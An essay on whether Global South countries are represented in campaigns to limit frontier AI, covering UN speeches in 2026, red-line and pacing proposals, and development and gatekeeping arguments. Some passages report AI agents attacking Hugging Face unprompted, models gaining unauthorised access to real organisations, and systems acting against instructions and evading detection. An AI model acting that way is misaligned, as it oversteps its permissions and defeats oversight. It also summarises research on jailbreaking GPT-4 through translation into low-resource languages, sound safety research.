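# Global South representation and legitimacy in international campaigns to limit AI

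## What the campaigns ask for, and what representation and legitimacy mean

In international campaigns to limit AI, scientists, advocacy groups, company leaders and some governments seek cross-border rules on what AI systems may do or how fast developers may improve them. Organisers usually describe AI as a danger to all of humanity. Critics answer that the signatories come mainly from North America, Europe and China, while developing countries care more about access to AI, economic development and the damage AI already does.

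Both sets of concerns came up on 23 September 2026, when the fifteen-member UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. "We will slow down as much as necessary," Amodei told the council, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), and both men asked for global safety standards. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, replied that Pakistan took the calls for a slowdown seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", a way for a few countries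 or companies to control who gets the technology. In the General Assembly the next day, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects these and similar statements.

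The split only partly followed national wealth. President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, while *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) counts both Brazil and Spain among the countries that urged restraint. Still, enough countries wanted a share in the decisions and the technology that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, mentioned this in the closing speech. Rahman said that 128 of 194 speakers had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reported that Rahman warned of a new divide in which a handful of countries and companies control the technology.

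### The calls for limits

Two short texts from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but later campaigns built on them. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, without demanding any particular policy. The drafters had trimmed it to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible, according to a news report on the site techyes.

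The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is more of a diplomatic project. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, both nonprofits, led the group that launched it on 22 September 2025, during that year's UN General Assembly. A red line is an internationally agreed prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI judged too dangerous to allow. The signatories urge governments to agree on such prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is now only weeks away. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that they distinguish uses from behaviours by who has the duty to comply. A ban on a use binds the people who deploy a system, even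 if the system could do the forbidden thing, while a ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not do it even when instructed to.

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much blunter demand, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg Government covered that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This is a capability-based prohibition, which limits how powerful a system may become whatever its purpose, unlike a use-based prohibition, such as a ban on AI for mass surveillance, which limits what people may do with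 a system. The statement does not specify which public has to buy in. A majority of Americans and a majority of the world's people are very different tests, and a campaign that makes public consent a condition for lifting its ban will eventually have to choose between them.

The most recent call, "Pacing the Frontier", has two versions that are easy to confuse. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safeguards can keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement under that title on 28 July 2026. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They did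 not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator thezvi thought this distinction was essential to winning so many signatures.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and he proposed a plan for doing so. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months, but he now thought a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately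 committed to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei's steps do not require a halt to training. They also classify governments as democratic or authoritarian, without mentioning rich and poor, so they do not obviously address Dar's worry about gatekeeping. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. ABC News observed that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace.

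### What "Global South" covers

The Global South roughly means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase in 1969 in an essay on the Vietnam War. It spread after the Cold War, when the division of countries into First, Second and Third Worlds no longer applied.

People object to the term "Global South" on several grounds. It is geographically inaccurate, since India lies wholly north of the equator and Australia, which is not counted as part of the Global South, lies wholly south of it. It also puts Singapore and Qatar, among the richest countries in the world per person, in the same category as Chad. Some scholars dislike the term because it suggests a common interest that these governments do not have, and the AI debate supports their objection. At the 2026 Assembly, Brazil urged restraint, while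 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance. Defenders reply that the term describes a shared position in world politics more than a shared policy. These are mostly countries with little influence in the institutions that write global rules, and their governments do organise on that basis.

The G77 is the main negotiating group of developing countries at the United Nations. Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, and it now has about 134 members. Its membership is useful for counting signatures because the list is public and analysts can't adjust it to suit an argument. The list has oddities, though. Mexico left after joining the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1994, while Chile stayed after joining the OECD in 2010. Other categories include different countries. Jahangir and Hendrix, who looked at governments outside the Western AI powers and China,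 included Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, none of which belongs to the G77.

China is hard to classify. The G77 lists it as a member, but China considers itself an outside supporter, so the group issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". Chinese officials call their country a developing one and a natural member of the Global South, yet Chinese and American companies build most frontier AI models. The organisations behind the Red Lines call include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, a Chinese model developer. Anyone who counts these organisations as Southern can report substantial Southern support without any signatures from Africa or Latin America.

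A fair count of signatories from the Global South has to show China separately. Suppose 100 people sign a letter, ten of them from China and eight from the rest of the G77. The Southern share is 18 per cent if China is included and 8 per cent if it is not. The comparison population also changes, since the G77 countries have roughly six and a half billion people with China and five billion without. Both shares are correct, but the smaller one is relevant to the complaint that countries without frontier AI have no say in limiting it.

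### Two kinds of representation

If the count shows that the Southern share is small, what has gone wrong depends on what representation is for. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and two of them matter here.

People have descriptive representation when those who represent them share their origin or situation. When Gbenga Sesan, who runs the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, signed the Red Lines call, Nigerians gained some descriptive representation among its supporters. People have substantive representation when someone advances their interests, whoever does it. If a group of European governments won a rule requiring developers to test their models in Hausa and Bengali before release, they would have represented Nigerians and Bangladeshis substantively, even if no Nigerian or Bangladeshi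 took part.

Pitkin thought resemblance was a weak basis for representation because it concerns what representatives are like, not what they do. A Kenyan on a panel may know nothing about Kenyan farmers, or may vote against their interests. But Pitkin also held that acting for people means being responsive to them, which is awkward for campaigners who say they are protecting everybody. A group in London or San Francisco that correctly works out what Bangladeshis need but never has to answer to them is closer to a guardian than a representative.

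The two kinds of representation can depend on each other. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argued in 1999 that descriptive representation helps a group's interests most when the group distrusts outsiders or when its interests are not yet settled. Both conditions seem to hold for AI. Few governments anywhere have a worked-out position on superintelligence, and anyone who claims to know already what Southern interests are may be guessing.

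### Two sources of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to be heeded, as distinct from the power to compel. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, traced it to two sources: who took part in a decision (input legitimacy) and good results (output legitimacy).

Mottley's demand for rules that every state has had the chance to shape is an appeal to input legitimacy. Karpf (2026) makes the same kind of appeal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objecting to Amodei by asking who should set the pace and whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Those questions would still apply even if Amodei's plan were excellent. Altman conceded much the same to the Security Council, saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems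 grow more powerful*, 2026).

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who signed the July statement, wrote that pacing need not start as a global mechanism, since the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with". The blogger thezvi, who approves of the wider effort, quotes the remark. Ball was talking about what would work. The corresponding argument for output legitimacy is that a deal between two governments that prevented a catastrophe would benefit people in Lagos as much as people in London, and that they would have reason to accept it whether or not anyone had asked them.

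Scharpf's worry about the European Union seems to strengthen that reasoning. He argued that people accept losing a vote when they feel they belong to the same community as the winners. Europeans hardly felt this, so the Union had to rely heavily on results. The world is even less of a community than Europe. But campaigners promise to prevent a disaster, and nobody can point to a disaster that did not happen. People who cannot check the results will look at who made the decision, so campaigners seem to have a good reason to care about participation even if they think only results count.

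Some complaints from developing countries also concern results rather than input. Dar's complaint about gatekeeping is one of these, because a slowdown could work as intended and still lock Pakistan out. A say in the decisions would address Mottley's complaint but not necessarily that of Dar, who would want some assurance about access.

### Individuals, organisations and governments

How much a signature adds to either kind of legitimacy depends on who signed. Individuals sign only for themselves, whatever their title. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed the Red Lines call, but his signature does not commit Colombia to anything. The call's organisers invite people "of significant standing or achievement", so the list of signatories reflects eminence as much as opinion. The Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 71,000 signatures, is closer to a petition.

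Organisations speak for a mission and answer to boards, members or funders. The Red Lines organisers record them on a separate form from individuals, so some voices appear twice. Sesan is listed among the individuals, for instance, and Paradigm Initiative among the organisations. Not everyone in an organisation shares its view. For example, Anthropic endorsed the July statement as a company when about a tenth of its staff had signed, according to an early tally that thezvi reproduced.

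Unlike scientists and charities, governments can vote at the UN, sign treaties and change their laws. This gave the 22 leaders who first supported Finland and Norway's September 2026 appeal for control of frontier models a kind of authority that laureates who sign appeals don't have. But governments also lose elections, and some never hold fair ones, so a minister's speech is uncertain evidence of what citizens want.

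Nigeria shows how much the three can differ. Sesan, Paradigm Initiative and Adetola Salau all support the Red Lines call. Salau is a special adviser to the country's education minister but signed as an individual. In September 2026 Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement to the General Assembly, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

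## The case that AI limits are an elite project

Shettima was speaking for a government that wants the economic benefits of AI, and many governments put those benefits first. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank in Geneva, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that for developing countries AI is "first and foremost a development issue". Most civil society groups and scholars who work in or on the Global South want limits on AI, often stricter ones than the companies propose. They tend to object instead that a small circle of Northern institutions and companies chose which dangers count and now offers to manage them.

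### Who set the agenda

In 2020 the Global Partnership on AI and The Future Society, which later helped launch the Red Lines call, looked at 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance. Europe and North America, with well under a fifth of the world's people, had produced 58 per cent of them. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, cites this figure and argues that supposedly universal principles for AI carry the assumptions of rich countries. Research is even more lopsided. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, reports that African researchers contribute less than 0.05 per cent of publications at AI conferences.

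Governments have discussed the dangers of advanced AI mainly at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In January 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, wrote with two partners that organisers usually admit people by invitation only and reserve the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups in the room. In their account, the resulting commitments covered "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and contained much less about labour, competition or children's safety.

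India hosted the February 2026 summit, the first in the Global South, but this did not satisfy the critics. *AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, reported that attendees were left wondering what the organisers meant by their motto of welfare and happiness for all. The AI Now essay had already accused Southern governments of advertising their own populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI policy in Africa, told the AI Now Institute that Meta had helped draft national AI strategies in African countries such as Nigeria. If so, a Nigerian minister in international talks may present a position that an American company helped write.

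A Rwandan state attorney asked in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times who experts mean when they discuss what "we" must do about AI, and whether this includes the Tuareg, refugees or rural women. The attorney gave the example of the Kinyarwanda verb *gukora*, "to work", which people used as a euphemism for killing during the 1994 genocide, and doubted that an AI system without that history would understand it.

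Okolo introduced a series of commentaries on these questions for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in February 2025. The series concerns the "Global Majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific that some authors prefer to "Global South". Okolo charged that discussions of AI safety dwell on speculative catastrophes and play down harms to society today, and made five recommendations:

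- research into how AI systems fail in these countries
- tests that draw on local knowledge, such as West African school-leaving exams
- safety frameworks from more than one intellectual tradition
- support for local researchers, datasets and models
- forums more open than the summits

A ban or a pause is not among them.

In the transcript of Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the contributors disagreed about how much was wrong. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who wrote about Oceania from an Indigenous perspective, said that the AI safety movement had failed and become "technological theology". Jam Kraprayoon wanted more attention to a frontier risk, because hundreds of thousands of people already work in scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia, and he expected AI to make such operations better at hacking and fraud. The proposed remedy was for American, British and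 European governments to bring Southeast Asian expertise into safety tests, strengthen safeguards in local languages and share defensive tools.

Other panelists saw safety differently, so quoting only Kereopa-Yorke would badly misrepresent the panel. Craig Ramlal, from the Caribbean, wanted the definition of safety to include control over data, economic resilience and the environment. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America had no clear definition and that Spanish perhaps lacked a perfect translation of the term. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African AI safety researchers, defined the field as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow.

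### The July 2026 joint statement

Southern organisations made their own collective demands on 3 July 2026, just before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The demands came from the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of 45 organisations, and the Global South Alliance, a coalition of 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

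They wrote that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". By their account, a handful of American and Chinese corporations control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while Southern communities supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water but have no power over the result. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American models alone drew about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent.

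The full text, in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), has five demands:

- An end to "AI extractivism". Developers would have to follow the precautionary principle, and countries would agree on a minimum floor for dignified work, diverse economies and knowledge, and a healthy planet.
- "Common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties under which every country has a duty and the rich ones carry more of it. In this case it means global commitments to underwrite locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South.
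- A worldwide moratorium under which nobody could sell or use AI that seriously threatens human rights. The coalitions name spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and the identification of people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. They also want governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold transnational corporations accountable for abuses in their supply chains.
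- Rules on cross-border data that respect each country's "development sovereignty" and let communities decide how others reuse their data.
- A global public computing facility, perhaps a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states fund together.

The moratorium is close to a use-based prohibition. It would stop companies from selling spyware but not from training a more powerful model, and its text does not mention superintelligence or extinction. A slowdown at the frontier would partly provide the precaution sought in the first demand and do almost nothing for the rest, so campaigners cannot assume that these coalitions would join them if invited. The coalitions do not oppose red lines, however. The alliance separately asked the UN to define red lines for uses of AI incompatible with human rights and democracy, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls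 for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*.

### Vulnerability and exposure

*Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* raises a more theoretical objection, about the meaning of "existential risk". Singh and Vale, two doctoral researchers at European universities, wrote the essay for the AI Now Institute, and it cites nothing later than 2021.

Singh and Vale start from the usual definition of an existential risk, which is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People who use this definition look mainly at the threat itself, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine. Singh and Vale add two factors from other scholars of catastrophe. Exposure is the extent to which a population is in the path of a threat, and vulnerability is how badly the threat hurts the people it reaches. The same cyclone may flood some basements in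 one country and kill thousands in another. When these factors are included, smaller harms can accumulate into what Singh and Vale call an "existentially adverse outcome" for a society, without any single world-ending event.

They then argue that Southern populations are more exposed and more vulnerable to harm, partly because of colonial history, and that AI development led by the North makes this worse. They give military, economic and environmental examples. Northern states mostly use autonomous weapons in places such as the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and a UN panel reported their use against retreating forces in Libya. Automation threatens outsourced jobs, such as call-centre work in the Philippines, in countries with weak social safety nets. Mining for AI hardware and dumping electronic waste damage countries whose environmental agencies have little money.

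Singh and Vale conclude that these dangers are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones that worry existential-risk researchers. They also use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's own categories to challenge that field. Bostrom counts "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable way, as an existential catastrophe. Singh and Vale think that a future with safe superintelligence, ecological collapse and widespread misery in vulnerable populations should probably qualify. They ask for a change in priorities rather than laws, with the risks that Southern populations face now and soon receiving greater concern than a distant apocalypse.

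The point about vulnerability seems right and is useful well beyond AI, but the claim of equal magnitude does not follow from it. A call centre worker in Manila who loses a job suffers a serious harm, but human extinction would kill that worker and everyone else. The job losses were also slower than the essay suggests. It cites a report that bots could handle 35 per cent of the work by the end of 2021, yet employment in Philippine outsourcing rose from about 1.3 million in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024, by the industry association's count. Vulnerability is also no reason to ignore frontier AI. If models can attack power grids, the countries with the fewest engineers to repair them are most at risk.

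### Harms already occurring

Data workers are probably the best documented case. They label examples for AI systems and screen out violent or sexual material. The Carnegie Endowment describes contractors in Kenya, India and the Philippines reviewing hundreds of items a day, often with little or no counselling. In January 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and murder for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), and recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm. Workers who agree to such interviews are not a random sample, so this count doesn't show how common such harm is across the industry.

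Safeguards have also been weaker in languages with little training data. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Guarani, Hmong and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of them in at least one of these languages, against about 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is long obsolete and the figure may be far too high for current models, but researchers have been slow to check. In 2025 Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received very little attention.

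When Tanzania's government tried AI tools to plan road repairs, the existing algorithms fell short because their developers had trained them on smooth American and European roads. More than 95 per cent of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt roads, according to Carnegie. Researchers had to label a new Tanzanian dataset by hand.

Nobody has a good total of AI incidents in the Global South. Okolo pointed out in the AI Now interview that databases of AI incidents contain little context on problems outside the United States, Britain, the European Union and other Western countries. A low count of Southern incidents is therefore weak evidence that few occur, and the critics can fairly include this gap in their complaint.

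### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Singh and Vale end by claiming that far-off apocalypses distract from real hazards. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* said much the same in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Two political scientists in Zurich have tested part of this causal claim.

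Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

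The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result suggested distraction: in the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

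Hoes and Gilardi's study is decent evidence against the simple version of the claim, at least for Americans and Britons who have just read a few headlines. It did not recruit anyone in Nairobi or Dhaka, where people may trust the messengers less and have more experience of the harms. Participants could also rate themselves as more worried about everything, whereas a foundation with a limited budget or a minister with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and leaves open whether existential narratives draw funding, expertise and regulation away from present harms.

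Such displacement could happen through definitions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents that many people define AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophe. If a funder adopts that definition, a study of biased credit scoring in Ghana does not count as a safety project, so it cannot compete for the money. But the critics still have to show that this happens on a large scale. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of their argument into steps: existential warnings increase hype and investment, which then distract from current harms. A simpler explanation for the link between warnings and investment is that ChatGPT caused the investment boom and the boom caused the warnings.

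The summits are an awkward example for the critics. According to the AI Now essay, the Bletchley meeting set off a heated debate about existing harms, despite its emphasis on existential risk. Later hosts replaced "safety" in the title with "action" and then "impact". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

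Some groups now treat the two sets of dangers as one cause. On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, the Nigerian group that signed, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The text cites experts' warnings of an existential threat alongside fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs. To end the moratorium, governments would have to establish independent certification, corporate disclosure, legal liability for human rights abuses and strict controls in sectors such as health and finance, and prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself beyond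 containment. The signatories include organisations that have documented present harms for years, and they evidently did not think that warning of an existential threat would distract from those harms.

### Warnings from the builders

The remaining charge is about motive. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. There is plenty of evidence for this, much of it from the companies' own staff. The employees' July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatories.

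Some critics go on to conclude that the danger is imaginary. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) called the existential-risk debate "speculative ideology" because neither self-improving AI nor AI that deliberately works against its developers' aims had appeared. That argument is much weaker now, since within a year AI was speeding up AI research. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, points to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found three cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

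In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, the Indian writers Samrat X and Sharma (2026) think that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone, since "the two are not mutually exclusive". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

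People who warn about AI can be right and still profit from the limits they propose, so it helps to ask whom a limit would bind. A halt to sales of frontier models, as in the September call, would reduce the leading companies' own revenue. A rule that only those companies could afford to meet, or a freeze that preserved their lead, would protect them from competitors in Bangalore or São Paulo. For this reason, Mithun MK supports a temporary pause only if American and Chinese companies cannot use it to stay ahead. The pause would include independent evaluators inside the companies and a say for countries without frontier laboratories.

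## The case for access and development first

Mithun MK's condition that a pause must not keep the leaders in AI ahead resembles what several governments told the United Nations in September 2026. Their ministers rarely denied that AI is dangerous. They said that their countries need the technology, have too little of it and would have to live with rules that others wrote. They disagreed on other points, so a campaigner who treats their speeches as one "Southern position" will misjudge most of them.

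### What the governments said

Nigeria came closest to dismissing the warnings. After his line about "paranoia", Vice President Shettima argued that what matters about a tool is its user's purpose and judgement, since an attacker can kill with a knife and a surgeon can save a life with one. He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. He then listed Nigeria's investments in broadband, digital public infrastructure and research, according to Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026).

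The knife comparison works for fraud or surveillance but not for a system that disobeys its user, one of the dangers the Security Council had discussed the day before. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Still, a government that shares Shettima's view of AI could support bans on particular uses without contradicting itself.

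President Milei of Argentina shares Nigeria's optimism about AI but little else. He told the Assembly that "prudence does not mean fear" and promised AI companies tax breaks, no preventive regulation and limited liability if they work with AI agents, according to Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026). He objects to state power, arguing in a passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote that government control of AI would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He also wants the West to lead AI development, whereas most of the other governments complained that too few countries lead it already.

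India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, based his case on sovereignty, defending "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", meaning its own models and its own decisions about using them. He also warned that misuse of AI could worsen bias and weaken mutual respect, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). A limit on the most powerful models would hardly affect India today. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern. But a right to build one's own models has no obvious upper limit, and a worldwide cap would require India to give up part of that right.

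The Democratic Republic of Congo and Bangladesh warned that the digital divide could turn into an AI divide. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity and brought up cobalt, a battery metal mined mostly in Congo. Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. They "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", she said (Reuters, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Dunya News, 2026).

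South Africa also tied its demand for a stake in the rules to its minerals. Malaysia, which hosts many data centres, complained that these use its water, energy and land while the main profits go elsewhere. Its foreign minister wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). These governments have something to bargain with, but Bangladesh has no comparable mineral or industry. Prime Minister Rahman's request for technology transfer and affordable access therefore depends much more on other countries' sense of fairness.

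Countries can put access and development first and still support limits on AI. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize told the Assembly that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. He also feared that poor governance would leave developing countries dependent on rules designed elsewhere. For a country of about 400,000 people, a global rule may be the only kind that affects OpenAI or DeepSeek.

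Pakistan came closest to the campaigners' position. Foreign Minister Dar told the Security Council that the first priority was human judgement and control at every stage of AI design, and that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of future capabilities, which is close to a definition of pacing. His condition was that no "handful of companies or capitals" should decide how to manage the risks, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Pakistan's defence minister had raised the same worry in September 2025, before Amodei's plan, when he told the council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", as reported in Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*.

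### What AI might be worth to poor countries

The economic hopes behind these speeches are large. The World Bank, whose *World Development Report 2026* deals with AI, has said that developing countries could achieve a century of development within a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, under the right conditions. Dunya News reports the two figures side by side, although the second is far smaller.

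If income per person grows at 2 per cent a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century. To rise that much in ten years, it would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year, more than double China's average during its boom decades. The IMF's 4 per cent is roughly what sub-Saharan Africa's economy adds in an ordinary year. The two institutions may not strictly contradict each other, because "development" also covers health and schooling, where rapid change is easier to imagine. But a finance minister would be wise to plan on the IMF's figure.

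Even the smaller number depends on things that many countries lack. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and the International Telecommunication Union estimates that fewer than four in ten Africans use the internet. Money is short too. In the address where he rejected paranoia about AI, Shettima also said that many developing countries spend heavily on debt service at the expense of education, health care and infrastructure. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, calculated in 2025 that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on either health or education. Their governments would have to pay for power lines, cables and teachers before AI could deliver much of what the World Bank describes.

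A slowdown at the frontier would not directly affect any of these obstacles. A clinic without electricity gains nothing from a stronger model, and models already on sale could do much of the work in health care, farming and teaching that Shettima hoped for. A reasonable reply is that cheap models usually follow expensive ones by a year or two, so slowing the frontier would eventually delay the affordable versions as well. In a country short of doctors, people would die because of that delay.

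So the economic premise is a much stronger argument for spending on electricity and schools than for opposing limits on frontier AI. It becomes a serious argument against limits if they also restrict the models, chips and data centres that developing countries could otherwise have, as the gatekeeping argument holds they would.

### How a limit can become a gate

The argument runs roughly as follows:

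1. When a limit takes effect, a few countries lead. Their companies already have the strongest models, most of the advanced chips, experienced staff and paying customers.
2. Somebody has to enforce the limit. The easiest things to control are chips, large data centres and the models' trained parameters, or weights, and the leading countries already control most of these.
3. Latecomers then need the leaders' permission or supplies to go further, while the leaders keep using and selling what they built earlier.
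4. The leaders also judge when it is safe to lift the limit, although their companies profit from every year in which no rival appears.

Dar told the Security Council that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion.

Whether a limit on AI would keep latecomers behind depends heavily on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and a latecomer's scores 20. A ceiling of 100 for everyone would let the latecomer catch up. A rule that nobody may improve by more than 10 per cent a year would preserve the leader's five-to-one advantage. After ten years at that rate, the scores would be about 259 and 52, and the gap would have grown from 80 points to 207. The latecomer would fare worst under a licensing rule that stopped unlicensed developers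 at 30 and licensed only companies with a long safety record.

Amodei's plan would start by slowing companies in democracies, including most of the leading ones, and would not obviously slow anyone in Pakistan. That step alone should narrow the gap. Dar has more reason to worry about enforcement and about restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. There is a real safety case for restricting the most powerful of these models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But the restriction would most hurt countries whose developers cannot afford to train their own.

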